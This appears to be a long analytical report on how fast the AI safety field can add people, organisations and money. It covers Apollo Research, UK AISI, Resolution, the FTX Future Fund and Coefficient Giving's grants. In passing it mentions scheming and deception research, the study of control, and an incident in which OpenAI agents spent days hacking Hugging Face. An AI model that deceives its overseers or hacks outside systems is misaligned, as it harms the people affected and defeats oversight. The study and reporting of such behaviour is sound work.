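Organisations that recruit from outside AI safety often have to choose between committed people with little experience and experienced people with little commitment. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* describes this mainly for senior operations staff, but says a similar choice comes up in most kinds of work. Career advisers such as Successif and High Impact Professionals try to bring in experienced people. According to the review, university groups are good at bringing in students, but the field lacks a way to bring in experienced people at scale.

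Some new programmes are for people in mid-career. *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (Larkin, 2026) lists the Anthropic Residency, which pays experienced technical leaders to do research for six weeks to six months, and M3, a paid fellowship for senior security professionals. Larkin added both in November 2026.

The field may have overlooked people who would be easy to recruit. The review claims that effective altruism organisers are almost the only pool of candidates outside AI safety with experience of building a field. When a reader questioned this, the author replied that other such people exist but are hard to find, because they don't share a job title or a professional community. Another commenter still found the claim astounding and pointed to environmental, labour and religious movements, which employ tens of thousands of organisers. The second commenter's argument is stronger,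 because the Sierra Club, for example, has chapters in every American state, and a recruiter could write to the people who run them. These organisers would still have to learn which kinds of AI safety work are useful, and the author is right that this takes time.

How much an outsider has to learn depends on the job. A security engineer who has protected a bank's computers already knows how attackers steal data and needs to learn how protecting an AI model differs. Someone who has managed a large biology laboratory can tell when a project is failing, and may become a good research manager without ever designing an AI experiment. Research on whether a model has hidden aims takes longer to learn, because even experts disagree about what counts as evidence.

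Scientists who already lead a group could add people to the field faster than any fellowship. If a machine learning professor with eight doctoral students moves half of the group's work to AI safety, the field gains four students and their supervisor, and the professor doesn't have to hire anyone. The institute that Tsimerman is starting may do something similar for mathematicians.

The conference papers suggest that many academics are already moving towards safety research without much help from its usual funders. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers at these conferences had a known safety organisation or funder behind them. By 2026 there were 150 safety papers, and only about a sixth had such backing.

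These researchers don't necessarily choose the topics that safety funders care about most. From 2019 to 2026, the conferences accepted 657 papers on interpretability but only nine on control, which studies how to use AI systems safely even if they are trying to cause harm. These counts understate some kinds of safety work, because many researchers publish in workshops or online instead. Still, a funder who wants more work on control will probably have to ask for it. Coefficient could offer grants to established academic groups that agree to work on a neglected question, and arrange for an experienced safety researcher to advise them in the first year.

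### Hiring contractors

Funders can also hire skilled people through companies that already employ them. *How much technical talent is there?* (Schons, Bermejo and colleagues, 2026), a study funded by Coefficient, looked for machine learning researchers inside consultancies. It screened 2,121 organisations and found 403 that offered machine learning services, with 3.27 million employees between them.

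The team then used keywords and language models to judge employees' LinkedIn profiles, and a statistical model to turn the judgements into an estimate for each firm. Their central estimate was 1,121 people with strong technical research skills (80% confidence interval 252 to 3,165). They detected nobody in 126 of the firms. Another 81 firms, where they were fairly confident of finding someone, accounted for almost 80% of the total.

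The estimate of 1,121 is less certain than it looks because it depends heavily on how well the statistical model corrects for errors. In tests, the final method wrongly accepted about 7% of people who lacked the skills. Without correction, that error rate would mean wrongly accepting about 240,000 of 3.27 million employees. The method can also miss many people. When Schons and colleagues tried it on Anthropic, which had about 2,000 employees, it found nine researchers. They called this implausibly low and attributed it to missing data and assumptions designed for consultancies.

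The work trials give more direct evidence. The team approached 97 companies and received 20 applications, and eight companies took part in a three-day trial. They had to program a new version of an "unlearning" method, which is meant to remove dangerous knowledge from a model, and add it to existing test software. Three companies scored over 90%, two earned a conditional recommendation for safety work, and three failed. The group was small and self-selected, but the results show that some consultancies can do demanding technical work at short notice.

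Schons and colleagues gave the same task to agents based on GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, which scored only 30–40%. AI companies have since released much more capable models, so this comparison is out of date. A funder considering contractors in December 2026 should repeat the trial with current models before signing a large contract, because AI may now be able to do some of the work more cheaply.

The companies charged between $45 and $350 an hour, except for two that did the trial for free. At 2,000 hours a year, that would be $90,000 to $700,000 per person. The top of this range is above METR's highest salary, but a contractor can start within weeks, and the client can stop paying when the project ends.

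Even the best consultancies wanted someone from outside to decide what the research should achieve and take responsibility for its direction. The study calls this person a "vision holder" and gives a senior alignment researcher as an example. Contractors therefore compete with trainees for the attention of the same few people. Contractors probably make better use of that attention, because a senior researcher can explain the goal to a skilled engineer without also teaching them how to run an experiment.

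There are also commercial obstacles, since small consultancies tended to say they had too few free staff and large ones often had a minimum contract size. If a tenth of the estimated 1,121 people were available at $200 an hour, they would cost about $45 million a year. If each senior researcher could direct four of them, the field would need 28 senior researchers with time to spare.

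## The time it takes to build or enlarge an organisation

Trained researchers still need somewhere to work. A funder can enlarge an existing group or help start a new one. Starting one takes much longer, because somebody has to decide to found it and then arrange the payroll, office and research plan that an existing group already has.

### Two organisations that started in 2023

Apollo Research, a nonprofit in London, studies whether AI models deceive the people who oversee them. It started at the end of May 2023 with a team of eight. According to its launch post, it had enough money to begin but was $1.4 million short for its first year. Open Philanthropy's *Apollo Research* (2023) lists a start-up grant of $1,535,480 that June.

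UK AISI began as a government taskforce within weeks of Apollo's founding, and its chair started work in June 2023. Soon renamed the Frontier AI Taskforce, it set up an advisory board of AI researchers and national security figures. It also had help that few nonprofits could buy. According to its first progress report, leading AI companies had already promised its researchers deep access to their models, and a data science team in the prime minister's office was helping to provide computing power.

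| Months since the start | Apollo Research | UK AISI |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Has a team of eight and some starter funding | Gets its chair |
| 5 | Shows at Britain's AI Safety Summit that a language model can deceive its user under pressure | Opens the same summit with demonstrations |
| 11–12 | Has 15 staff | Has more than 30 technical researchers |
| 17–18 | Tests OpenAI's o1 before release and publishes a paper on scheming | Publishes a test of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, done before release with its American counterpart |
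| 34–36 | Has three people in a new San Francisco office and plans to open another in Washington | Publishes a test of the hacking skills of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview |

Apollo's work on scheming, in which a model secretly pursues aims its developers don't share, reached a wide audience. Apollo Research (2024) reports that experts and journalists cited the summit demonstration, and its *18-month update* (2024) reports that outlets including Time and The Times covered the later findings.

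Both organisations had work to present after five months, probably because the summit gave them a deadline. Both then took about another year to publish pre-release tests of a leading model. The similar timing is surprising, because by May 2024 UK AISI had twice as many technical researchers as Apollo had total staff. AI companies decide when outsiders may test a new model, so their decisions may have determined how long both groups took.

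Some work also began earlier than the publication dates suggest. UK AISI was less than eight months old when it began testing models before their release, and it may have influenced companies long before the public read any results. It had grown quickly by then. Its *Third progress report* records 23 new researchers since the previous October, along with leaders recruited from DeepMind and Oxford.

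Starting an organisation usually takes longer than Apollo's record suggests. Many of Apollo's founding members had already worked together, and they agreed on a fairly concrete research plan before they launched. A funder who starts with an idea and no team would also have to allow time for people to meet, learn the subject and decide what to do.

An organisation also needs more than good research to become influential. Geoffrey Irving, who was UK AISI's chief scientist, told Reed (2026) that governments sometimes listen only to other governments. UK AISI would present its own research together with work by groups such as METR and Apollo, and other governments took this more seriously than they would have taken the nonprofits' work alone. A new nonprofit without such a partner might need much longer to get governments' attention.

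### How many months each step takes

| Step | Documented cases | Does money shorten it? |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a founder | None needed at Apollo, which began with a team; some projects that Coefficient wants have never had one | A little, by paying people to search |
| Legal set-up | 16–19 months until Apollo had non-profit status in the United States, but no delay to its research | Hardly, but a sponsor removes most of the wait |
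| First hires | 8 months for Apollo to grow from 7 to 15 people; about 4 months for UK AISI to add 23 researchers | Yes, if the money is secure for long enough |
| Office and computing | About 2 months for Resolution to secure an office | Yes |
| Choosing a research plan | About 9 months for Apollo to try a new method that mostly failed | Hardly |
| First results | 5 months to a demonstration, 17–18 months to published tests of a leading model before release | Partly, by paying for more experiments |

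These steps overlap, so the total time is shorter than the sum of their durations. Apollo, for example, did research for a year and a half before it finished its legal set-up. It could do this because an established charity, Rethink Priorities, acted as its fiscal sponsor, receiving grants on Apollo's behalf and letting it operate under the charity's legal status. Apollo planned to leave this arrangement after 6 to 12 months. At 18 months it was still preparing to leave, and expected to gain autonomy and save money when it did. Slow paperwork can therefore delay these benefits without delaying an organisation's first results.

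Money helps most with hiring, though both the size and length of a grant matter. Apollo lost some people to industry because it couldn't match industry salaries or make firm offers quickly enough. It added, in a comment on Manifund's *Apollo Research*, that a short runway (little time before the money runs out) may make it impossible to hire very senior staff, even those who want to join. Few people will leave a secure job for an employer that might run out of money within a year.

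Apollo Research reports that new employees were typically ready to contribute to its core projects within one or two weeks, compared with the six months in the first section's example. But joining a project that someone else has planned is much easier than leading a new one, so new employees will take longer to start contributing at a group that hires faster than it can plan projects.

The training organisation Kairos (2026) has also become more optimistic about beginners. It used to expect the best people in its programmes to take one to three years to have an impact, and now expects five to nine months. It attributes the change mainly to urgency, since more people now drop out of university or leave well-paid jobs to work on AI safety. These figures describe only the most promising participants, perhaps the top tenth in one programme, so a funder shouldn't apply them to the average new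 hire. Kairos also admits that it is hard to say exactly who belongs in this group.

Choosing a research plan is the hardest step to speed up. Apollo tried to develop a new framework for interpretability, and a method based on it, in about nine months. The results were mostly negative, and Apollo concluded that it had moved to large models before it knew enough about small ones. A bigger computing budget would have allowed larger experiments without correcting that mistake. Apollo also kept its interpretability work private for the first six months because it feared helping companies build more capable models. It later found that the loss of outside feedback had done more harm than it expected. Outside advisers might have saved it some of this time for very little money.

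### Three large grants in 2026

In 2026, Coefficient made grants to one new organisation, Resolution ($160 million), and two established ones, Redwood Research (more than $70 million over two years) and Epoch AI ($68 million over three years).

Resolution launched in June under the name Sequent (Clark, 2026, *Import AI 461*). Researchers from UK AISI's alignment team founded it with Timaeus, a group that applies mathematical theories of learning to alignment. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, the grant was confirmed six weeks after its first conversation with Coefficient. Pirate Wires reported the grant on 10 July (*Resolution lands $160M commitment*, 2026), so the two must have been talking by the end of May, before the launch.

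According to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 445*, Resolution had an office and almost 30 staff by early August. It originally aimed for 40 to 80 people after two years. This seems to suggest that, with enough money, people can build an organisation in a couple of months.

However, Resolution grew so fast partly by merging with Timaeus, and the people it took from Timaeus and UK AISI were already working on AI safety. UK AISI lost its chief scientist. If, for example, 20 of the 30 came from those two groups, the field would have grown by at most ten people.

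The merger may still be worthwhile if these people do better work together. Resolution argues that separate groups might share ideas only every six months, which would allow very few exchanges if superintelligence is a few years away. It also expects AI companies to demand strong security before they let outsiders use their most advanced models, and one large organisation can pay for that once rather than separately for each small group. These arguments are sensible, but Resolution is only about six months old, so it is too early to judge them by its research.

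The grant's terms reduce the risk of committing more money than Resolution can use. The base is $108 million, and the other $52 million depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing Resolution needs. Resolution needs computing because it wants AI systems to do much of the theorem proving and experimental work. It can increase spending on computing faster than it can hire, provided its researchers have time to check the results. Resolution isn't confident that this automation will work in time, because mistakes in research that depends on judgement can be very hard to catch.

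Irving told Reed that he expects superintelligence in roughly two to three years, though he said it could take 10 to 20. If his main forecast is right, Resolution would have reached full size under its original plan at about the time superintelligence arrived. Its early hiring therefore matters a great deal, even if some of the new staff were already in the field.

Redwood's grant comes to more than $35 million a year. One of its earlier grants from Open Philanthropy was $10.7 million over 18 months, or about $7 million a year, so the current grant alone pays about five times that rate. Redwood started with four grants totalling $9.42 million, according to Open Philanthropy, which called it a new institution at the time.

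An established group can also respond to events at once. Redwood Research's *Pioneering threat assessment and mitigation for AI systems* lists a joint report with METR, dated 26 August 2026, on an incident in which OpenAI agents spent several days hacking Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Redwood's chief scientist and two METR employees investigated the incident. Coefficient recommended the $70 million at around the same time, so the new money probably contributed little to the investigation. The report is better evidence that earlier grants had funded a team that could drop other work to investigate an emergency.

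Epoch's grant is worth about $23 million a year, at least 2.7 times Coefficient Giving's average yearly support over the previous four years. This fits Coefficient's statement that Epoch is roughly tripling its capacity. Epoch plans to expand its work on benchmarks and data and to add programmes on the economics of AI.

Epoch can skip several of the steps in the table. Epoch AI's *We’re a team of scientists investigating the future of AI* already listed software engineers and finance and personnel staff in April 2026. Epoch can therefore hire researchers without first setting up payroll or building a website. It still has to find those researchers, and its new programmes will need leaders.

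Other groups are growing too. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* announces commitments from several funders in 2025, which FAR.AI said in its January 2026 summary will pay for more research and field-building. Kairos has $50 million from Coefficient for two years. It grew from three staff in January 2026 to 12 later that year, and aims to have 18 by the end of the year. It has also grown by taking over existing programmes, including SPAR, a large research training programme that now has five times as many participants as when Kairos adopted it. A takeover immediately gives the new managers an established name and past participants, but it helps only if they improve or enlarge the programme.

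### What fast growth does to an organisation

A larger group needs managers. Suppose each person can supervise six others. A leader can then supervise six researchers directly, but needs six managers to supervise 36. If the group's original six researchers, who know the work best, become the managers, they will spend much less time on research just as 36 newcomers arrive. Managers hired from outside would have to learn the subject and win the researchers' trust.

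Resolution hopes to avoid some of this by dividing itself into research areas. Each area's director will report to Irving but have considerable freedom over what to study, whom to hire and how the team works. This spares Irving many decisions and should preserve some advantages of a small team. But several people will set hiring standards, so Irving may find out late that one of them has set theirs too low.

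Someone also has to run the organisation from day to day. In August, Resolution had almost 30 staff and $160 million but was still looking for a chief operating officer to lead fundraising, partnerships with AI companies and internal systems. Until it hires one, the founders or their colleagues have to do this work, which leaves them less time for alignment.

Fast hiring can also lower standards. Kairos had three staff in January, so at least nine of its 12 people later in the year were new. New staff normally learn what counts as good work from longer-serving colleagues, and a team like this has few of them. Hiring also takes up those colleagues' time. If filling each post takes 60 hours of interviews and test tasks, including those for rejected candidates, filling 20 posts takes 1,200 hours, or two-thirds of one person's working year.

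Apollo reports no decline. It hired five people in the second half of 2024, all of them its first choices, and its applicants were becoming more senior. This is encouraging, but the claim comes from an update that also asks for donations, and five hires in six months is much slower growth than Resolution and Kairos have attempted.

Some people warned Apollo early on that it was growing too fast. Apollo agreed that a group short of ideas shouldn't expand, but answered that its team worked well together and that only the number of experiments it could run was limiting its research. In a later account of its first year, it admitted that some projects had been too broad and that it had to cut one of them drastically. This weakens its answer somewhat, because the plan was less ready for more people than Apollo had thought.

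Fundraising also draws leaders away from research. Apollo complained of this after 12 months and again after 18. Over that time, it had typically had enough money for the next nine months. A grant for several years would have saved its leaders much of this time. But even a very large grant doesn't end the problem. Resolution wants to raise at least ten times its initial target of $100–150 million if its methods work, so its leaders will soon be looking for donors again.

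### Finding people to start organisations

All of this assumes somebody wants to start or run the organisation. Marius Hobbhahn, Apollo's chief executive, argued in *There should be more AI safety orgs* (2023) that the field needed new organisations because existing ones were growing too slowly to employ all the talented people who wanted to work on AI safety. He admitted he was biased, having just founded Apollo. The grants to Redwood and Epoch have since weakened his argument, but neither group is likely to take on every neglected problem.

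Founders are scarce partly for the same reason that research managers are. According to *AI safety undervalues founders*, researchers often get more status, more pay and better access to offices and advisers than people who build organisations. Many of the best-known founders, such as Hobbhahn and METR's Beth Barnes, also work in research-heavy roles. A talented organiser with no research record may therefore conclude that the field has little use for them.

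Resolution says that the field lacks experienced researchers who could help found new groups, and concedes that it may make this shortage worse because it will be trying to hire the same people. It also doesn't plan to take on researchers who still need a lot of mentoring, so it won't train many replacements. Very large grants in general could have this effect, since a well-paid job at a secure organisation makes the risk of founding a new one less attractive.

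In late 2025 Coefficient Giving advertised for a recruiter to help its grantmakers headhunt founders. In 2026 it launched a much broader effort, Project Tailwind. According to *Project Tailwind*, this combines a public call for founders with talent scouts, a bounty for anyone who refers a successful founder, more direct approaches to candidates, and pitch days and workshops with other organisations.

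Scouts and bounties let Coefficient search beyond its own contacts without using much more of its grantmakers' time. Coefficient thinks many employees of AI companies could do more good by starting their own projects. An engineer at one of these companies may know that a colleague is restless and good at leading people, which a grantmaker could not learn from a public profile. Coefficient can find such a person through a bounty, but it still has to judge whether they can lead an organisation, and the person still has to decide to leave their job.

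Tailwind also gives founders substantial autonomy and asks them to work out for themselves how their project would reduce the risks from AI, according to its listing on the effective altruism movement's *Opportunities Board*. This should help avoid the problems of having founders carry out somebody else's plan. It also means that Coefficient can't be sure of filling a particular gap, because a founder recruited to work on treaty verification may come to prefer another problem.

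Incubators help new founders with advice, contacts and practical support. Kairos lists Catalyze, Halcyon and one run by BlueDot, a training organisation. It thinks the existing incubators do too little for non-technical projects, especially when the founders already know AI safety well, and plans to open its own, Kairos Labs, in early 2027. It wants to make running a new nonprofit much easier.

An incubator can shorten the legal set-up and help a founder avoid common hiring mistakes. It helps less with choosing a research plan, unless its advisers know the subject well. It also will not produce many organisations if few people apply, so Tailwind and the incubators depend on each other.

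### How much of a grant's work is finished in time

Suppose a grant pays for three years of work, which a group does at a steady rate after a delay of L years. If transformative AI arrives T years after the grant, the share of the work done by then is (T − L)/3, with a minimum of 0 and a maximum of 1.

The table compares an existing group with a delay of half a year and a new group with a delay of a year and a half. Apollo and UK AISI took about a year and a half to publish pre-release tests of a leading model. The last column shows how many times more valuable the new group's work must be per month to achieve as much as the existing group by the deadline.

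| Years until transformative AI (T) | Existing group (L = 0.5) | New group (L = 1.5) | How much better the new group's work must be |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17% | 0% | It can't catch up |
| 2 | 50% | 17% | 3 times |
| 3 | 83% | 50% | 1.7 times |
| 4 | 100% | 83% | 1.2 times |

A new organisation has to be exceptional to justify the wait if two years are left, but only slightly better if four years are left. Small delays matter most when the deadline is near. If an incubator saves the new organisation three months, its share after two years rises from 17% to 25%, but if the funder first spends six months looking for a founder, the share falls to zero.

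A funder who doesn't know the deadline should calculate how much of its work each group would finish by each possible deadline, then average the results. If one year and four years are equally likely, the existing group finishes 58% of its work on average and the new one 42%. A funder who instead used the average deadline, two and a half years, would get 67% and 33% and greatly overestimate the new group's disadvantage.

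The delay in the formula, L, is longer than the wait for the first useful output, because few groups reach full speed all at once. In the first section's example, the first hires became productive after nine months and the last after 18, so L is the average of these waits, 13.5 months. The formula then gives 29% after two years and 63% after three, the same shares as in the example.

The formula leaves out the possibility that a group fails. If one new organisation in three produces nothing, the expected share after two years drops from 17% to 11%. The formula also omits what the new staff would have achieved in their old jobs.

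The value of a month of work also depends on when it is done. Apollo's summit demonstration mattered partly because important decision-makers were there, and an equally good one six months later might have had far less effect. On the other hand, if AI tools keep making researchers faster, a month of work in 2028 could produce much more than a month in 2026, which would help groups that start late but still finish in time.

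An existing group also takes longer to put a larger grant to use. A group of ten researchers could probably find work for three more within half a year. With money for 30 more, it would need new managers, a larger office and several new research plans, and might take almost as long as a new organisation. The short delay in the table therefore applies only to a limited amount of money at each group.

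The comparison also assumes that both groups would do the same kind of work. If nobody is developing technology to verify AI treaties, giving more money to Epoch won't get half of that work done in two years. The funder is then choosing between 17% of a kind of work the field lacks and 50% of a kind it already has. On short timelines, new organisations make most sense for problems like this, where the first work may be worth several times as much as an addition to an established programme.

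## How fast money was absorbed from 2022 to 2026

McAleese's counts suggest that the number of people in AI safety grows by 25% to 40% a year. But Coefficient's commitments to the field doubled in 2025 and are on track to almost triple in 2026. Either the field can use money faster than it can add people, or much of the new money has not yet paid for any work. Funders had tried to move money very quickly once before, in 2022, and the people who ran that attempt published figures on how each of their methods performed.

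### The FTX Future Fund

The FTX Future Fund opened in late February 2022 with the aim of improving humanity's long-term prospects. Most of its money came from Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. Beckstead, leopold and colleagues (2022) reported in *Future Fund June 2022 Update* that the fund had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million in its first four months. Its team had four or five people.

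| Method | How it worked | Grants | Total | For AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regranting | More than 100 people had budgets of $100,000 to a few million dollars | 168 | $31m | $11m |
| Open call | More than 1,700 people and groups applied within three weeks | 69 | $27m | $5m |
| Staff-led grants | The team found the projects itself | 25 | $73m | $5m |

Only about $20 million of the total went to AI. Another $34 million went to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with its resources, and some of that probably helped recruit safety researchers. Spending $20 million on AI in four months was fast for the time. That rate comes to about $60 million a year, more than the $46 million that Coefficient committed to technical safety in 2024.

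The fund moved most of its money through a few large grants. The 41 grants of $500,000 or more totaled $109 million, while the 119 grants below $50,000 totaled $2 million. The largest staff-led grant was $15 million to Longview Philanthropy. Longview makes grants itself, so after FTX paid out the money, Longview still had to find someone who could use it.

Regranting was the team's favourite method. It took them less than half as much time per dollar as the open call, and they thought they wouldn't otherwise have known about most of the projects. But the regrantors were slow to spend. By mid-June they had used $31 million of the more than $100 million the fund had set aside for them to use by October. More than half had made no grants, although a few had spent their whole budget and received another.

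The open call took the team about twice as long as they had hoped. They wanted to attract founders outside their usual circles, but most of the good applications came from people who already worked on these problems. They also wanted projects that could start small and grow very large, yet some applicants asked for tens or hundreds of millions of dollars at the start. A commenter called Locke_USA objected that three weeks is too short for someone with a full-time job to plan a new organisation. That seems right, so the call is weak evidence about how many founders a slower and better-advertised search might find.

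The pace had dropped by the end of the summer. Fortune (2022) put the fund's total at $160 million by 1 September, so it awarded roughly $28 million in the two months or so after the June update, compared with an average of $33 million a month in its first four months. This was partly because the team chose not to run another open call. They had also expected their own grants to include some "low-hanging fruit", and they didn't think this kind of grantmaking could grow very much.

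Some accounts of FTX's giving include a much larger figure, more than $530 million for AI-related organisations. About $500 million of that was an investment in Anthropic, so the total is weak evidence of how much grant money AI safety could use in 2022.

### What the collapse did to grantees

FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022. The Future Fund's team resigned and warned that the fund would probably be unable to pay many of the grants it had promised.

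Korbinian Kettnaker started a PhD at Cambridge the month before FTX failed. He was relying on a $158,000 grant from the fund, which had not yet paid him. His college gave him until 31 January to find another funder, and he left the next day, according to *Collapse of FTX deprives academics of grants, stokes fears of forced repayment* (Howcroft, 2023).

People who had already been paid were also at risk, because American bankruptcy law can force recipients to return payments made in the 90 days before a company files. One student told Howcroft about trying to return a grant of more than $150,000. A lawyer had heard from about a dozen recipients of between $100,000 and $2 million. None of those he had spoken to had received a formal demand, but FTX had two years to bring claims. A cautious grantee would have stopped spending in the meantime, so some grants did not fund work even after they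 had been paid.

Nobody seems to have counted the people who left jobs because of the fund. One later guess is that perhaps hundreds did and came to regret it. After the collapse, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient) gave $753,162 to help individual grantees change careers, enough to pay 15 people $50,000 each. It supported organisations separately.

Open Philanthropy then raised its funding standard. In November 2022 it paused most new commitments in AI safety, biosecurity and related areas while it decided how good a grant had to be. Its staff ranked nearly all the grants they had made in the previous 18 months, along with some made by FTX's funders, and chose a cut-off that they could afford for years to come. About 40% of Open Philanthropy's own grants by value would have passed the new standard outright, and another 30% would have passed only under certain conditions. Its best single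 estimate of the share that would have passed was 55%.

The Long-Term Future Fund, which makes small grants to individuals and new projects, also couldn't fund all the work it thought was good enough. EA Funds' *April 2023* (2023) says the fund put on hold roughly the bottom 40% of the grants that met its standard, because it didn't know how much money it would have.

Open Philanthropy said it had become stricter because other funders had less money, shares in Meta (the source of its main donors' wealth) had fallen, and more people were applying with good projects. It did not say that AI safety had received more than it could use in 2022, and it expected its total spending in these areas to stay level or rise. By the standard of 2022, then, the field could have used more money in 2023 than it got. People who had changed careers during the boom now faced a higher standard than the one that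 had led them to move.

### Coefficient's slow year

In its review of 2024, Open Philanthropy, the largest funder, reported committing roughly $50 million to technical safety research. It called this rate of spending "too slow" and said it was now trying to catch up.

Open Philanthropy gave two main reasons: it had struggled to hire qualified senior people, and its earlier technical grants had achieved less than it hoped. One search for an experienced technical safety specialist had failed before Favaloro took over the programme in late 2024. The hiring problem had also hurt information security, because for some years nobody had clear responsibility for it. Looking back, Open Philanthropy thought it had been slow to see that AI progress was making safety research more productive. Researchers who have capable models can test a predicted danger directly and then try out remedies.

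If Open Philanthropy held back because it was missing an employee, researchers could have put more money to good use in 2024, and the funder failed to get it to them. If it held back because past grants had in fact achieved little, the field had less capacity by Open Philanthropy's standard, and holding back made sense. Open Philanthropy now thinks it held back for too long, but it had some reason to do so at first, because when it began funding AI safety around 2015, the field had few researchers and they had no clear idea which problems to work on.

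Early in 2025 the funder still didn't know whether it could find projects that would "cost-effectively (and rapidly) absorb the available capital". It invited proposals on a list of research directions and simplified its approval process for those proposals. Its technical safety grants rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025, spread over more than 200 grants.

The low starting point makes later growth look more impressive. Coefficient's broader total for technical safety, security and field-building (training people and connecting them with one another) was $168 million in 2024, so reaching $1 billion in 2026 is an almost sixfold increase. If it had committed $300 million in 2024, as it perhaps should have, the increase would be just over threefold.

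### From $168 million to $1 billion

Coefficient Giving committed $351 million to these three areas in 2025 and expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026, including the $352 million it committed in August.

Coefficient Giving did not expect this. In March 2026 its chief executive wrote that AI giving might not "increase dramatically" that year, because some teams would be helping to start organisations that could grow in 2027 and 2028. Coefficient Giving called this the better choice if it conflicted with increasing giving in 2026. Five months later it committed more in a month than it had in a year. If the largest funder in the field can misjudge its own grants this badly, outsiders' forecasts of how much money the field can absorb deserve little trust.

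The growth in 2025 must have come from many separate projects that Coefficient liked, because its technical grants that year averaged less than $800,000. The growth in 2026 came from much larger grants. Most of the grants above $20 million that Coefficient has ever made to reduce catastrophic risks date from this year. Resolution and Redwood Research together account for more than $230 million, nearly a quarter of the expected $1 billion. The 2025 figures are therefore better evidence that good projects had lacked funding than the 2026 figures, which mainly reflect Coefficient's confidence that a few teams can handle far bigger budgets.

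### Other funders

Coefficient's share of the total is shrinking because other funders are growing faster. Longview mostly advises wealthy donors on their grants. Macroscopic Ventures, a Swiss nonprofit, funds work on AI misuse and on cooperation between AI systems, as well as animal welfare. Schmidt Sciences, a foundation funded by Eric and Wendy Schmidt, mainly supports academics. The table gives rough estimates of each funder's AI safety giving as of August 2026.

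| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400m | $1,000m |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60m | $350m |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35m | $30m |
| Macroscopic Ventures | $30m | $100m |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10m | $20m |
| Manifund | $6m | $6m |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250m |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $20m |
| BlueDot Impact | $0 | $4m |
| Total | $541m | $1,780m |

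Two smaller funds are missing from the table. AISTOF, which pays for urgent projects, has raised about $10 million a year, and the Long-Term Future Fund gives away perhaps $3 million.

On these figures, the total more than triples and Coefficient's share falls from 74% to 56%. But the 2026 column is much less reliable than the 2025 one. Longview's $350 million comes from doubling what it directed in the first half of the year. The OpenAI Foundation's figure is a guess based on $130 million of grants so far and a plan to give away $1 billion across all causes. Macroscopic's $100 million may include grants for animals. Even counting only Longview's first-half amount and the OpenAI Foundation's $130 million, the total would be nearly $1.5 billion.

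Some dollars also appear in the table more than once. For example, Coefficient has funded BlueDot, and Dustin Moskovitz is helping to fund both Coefficient's grants and Lightcone Commons. This double counting probably doesn't change the overall trend, because most of the growth comes from the largest funders.

Only part of Manifund's $6 million came through its regranting programme, and the rest came through other parts of the platform. According to Manifund's *Where regrantors give*, its regrantors spent $2.0 million of a $2.1 million budget in the cycle that began in spring 2025. That is 95% of the budget, a much larger share than the FTX regrantors spent, but the FTX regrantors had about fifty times as much to give away.

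### Figures that seem to disagree

Published totals for Coefficient can differ by a factor of 25, mostly because they cover different kinds of work.

| Figure | Year | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| About $40 million, $46 million or $50 million | 2024 | Technical safety |
| Over $140 million, or $157 million | 2025 | Technical safety, before and after the year ended |
| $168 million | 2024 | Technical safety, security and field-building |
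| $351 million | 2025 | Technical safety, security and field-building |
| About $400 million | 2025 | Public grants from two Coefficient funds, including AI governance |
| Over $1 billion | 2025 | All causes, including global health and animal welfare |
| Over $1 billion | 2026 | Technical safety, security and field-building, as expected in September |

The last two rows differ in scope. Coefficient expects to commit as much to these parts of AI safety in 2026 as it gave to everything in 2025, so the similar figures don't mean that its giving has stayed flat.

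The $400 million figure also makes growth look slower than it was, because it includes governance, which the $1 billion figure apparently leaves out. The fairest comparison is $351 million to $1 billion, at least a 2.8-fold increase. Public grant lists can also understate funding. Open Philanthropy explained that its database generally left out grants it advised other donors to make, and some grants are never published.

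### Commitments run ahead of spending

Grantees may not spend much of this money until later years. To see how much difference the delay can make, suppose that every Coefficient grant pays for two years of work at a steady rate and Coefficient makes its grants evenly through the year. Grantees then spend a quarter of a year's commitments in the same year, half in the next and a quarter in the year after that. Suppose also that commitments were steady at $168 million a year before 2024.

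| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Committed during the year | $168m | $351m | $1,000m |
| Spent by grantees during the year | $168m | $214m | $468m |
| Committed but unspent at the end of the year | $168m | $305m | $838m |

Commitments grow sixfold in two years, but spending grows less than threefold. At the end of 2026, grantees still have $838 million to spend. The real amount could be higher, because Coefficient made many of its 2026 grants late in the year and some of them last three years. If commitments before 2024 were lower than the example assumes, spending would have started lower and grown somewhat faster.

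Grantees may never receive some of the promised money, such as the conditional part of Resolution's grant. Other money is meant for results that are years away. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, hopes to achieve three to five major technical breakthroughs by 2028, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*. The AI Futures Project forecasts that a superhuman AI researcher will arrive before then.

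Renewals add less new money than their full amount, because they partly replace earlier grants. Epoch AI now gets about $23 million a year from Coefficient, of which as little as $14 million may be new.

A grantee can also spend more without doing more. Coefficient now encourages its strongest grantees to ask for larger computing budgets and higher salaries so they can compete for talented people. Raises for existing staff don't add anyone to the field, though they may be worth the money if they keep good researchers from leaving for AI companies.

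Coefficient has a good reason to commit money before grantees can use it. It argues that organisations need time to plan and hire, so a dollar today is worth more to them than a dollar in two years, and it wants them to be ready if the new donors arrive. Secure funding also makes hiring easier. On this view, large commitments help create absorptive capacity, and the gap between commitments and spending is deliberate. But the gap becomes a problem if transformative AI arrives while the $838 million is still unspent.

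### Money, people and papers

Growth in the AI safety workforce and in published research gives some idea of what the money has bought, although the available figures cover different years.

| Measure | Earlier figure | Later figure | Average growth a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient's commitments | $168m (2024) | $1,000m (2026, expected) | 144% |
| Spending in the example above | $168m (2024) | $468m (2026) | 67% |
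| People working on AI safety | 400 (2022) | 1,100 (2025) | 40% |
| People in technical safety research | About 300 (2022) | 600 (2025) | 26% |
| Safety papers at ten conferences | 160 (2023) | 1,282 (2025) | 183% |

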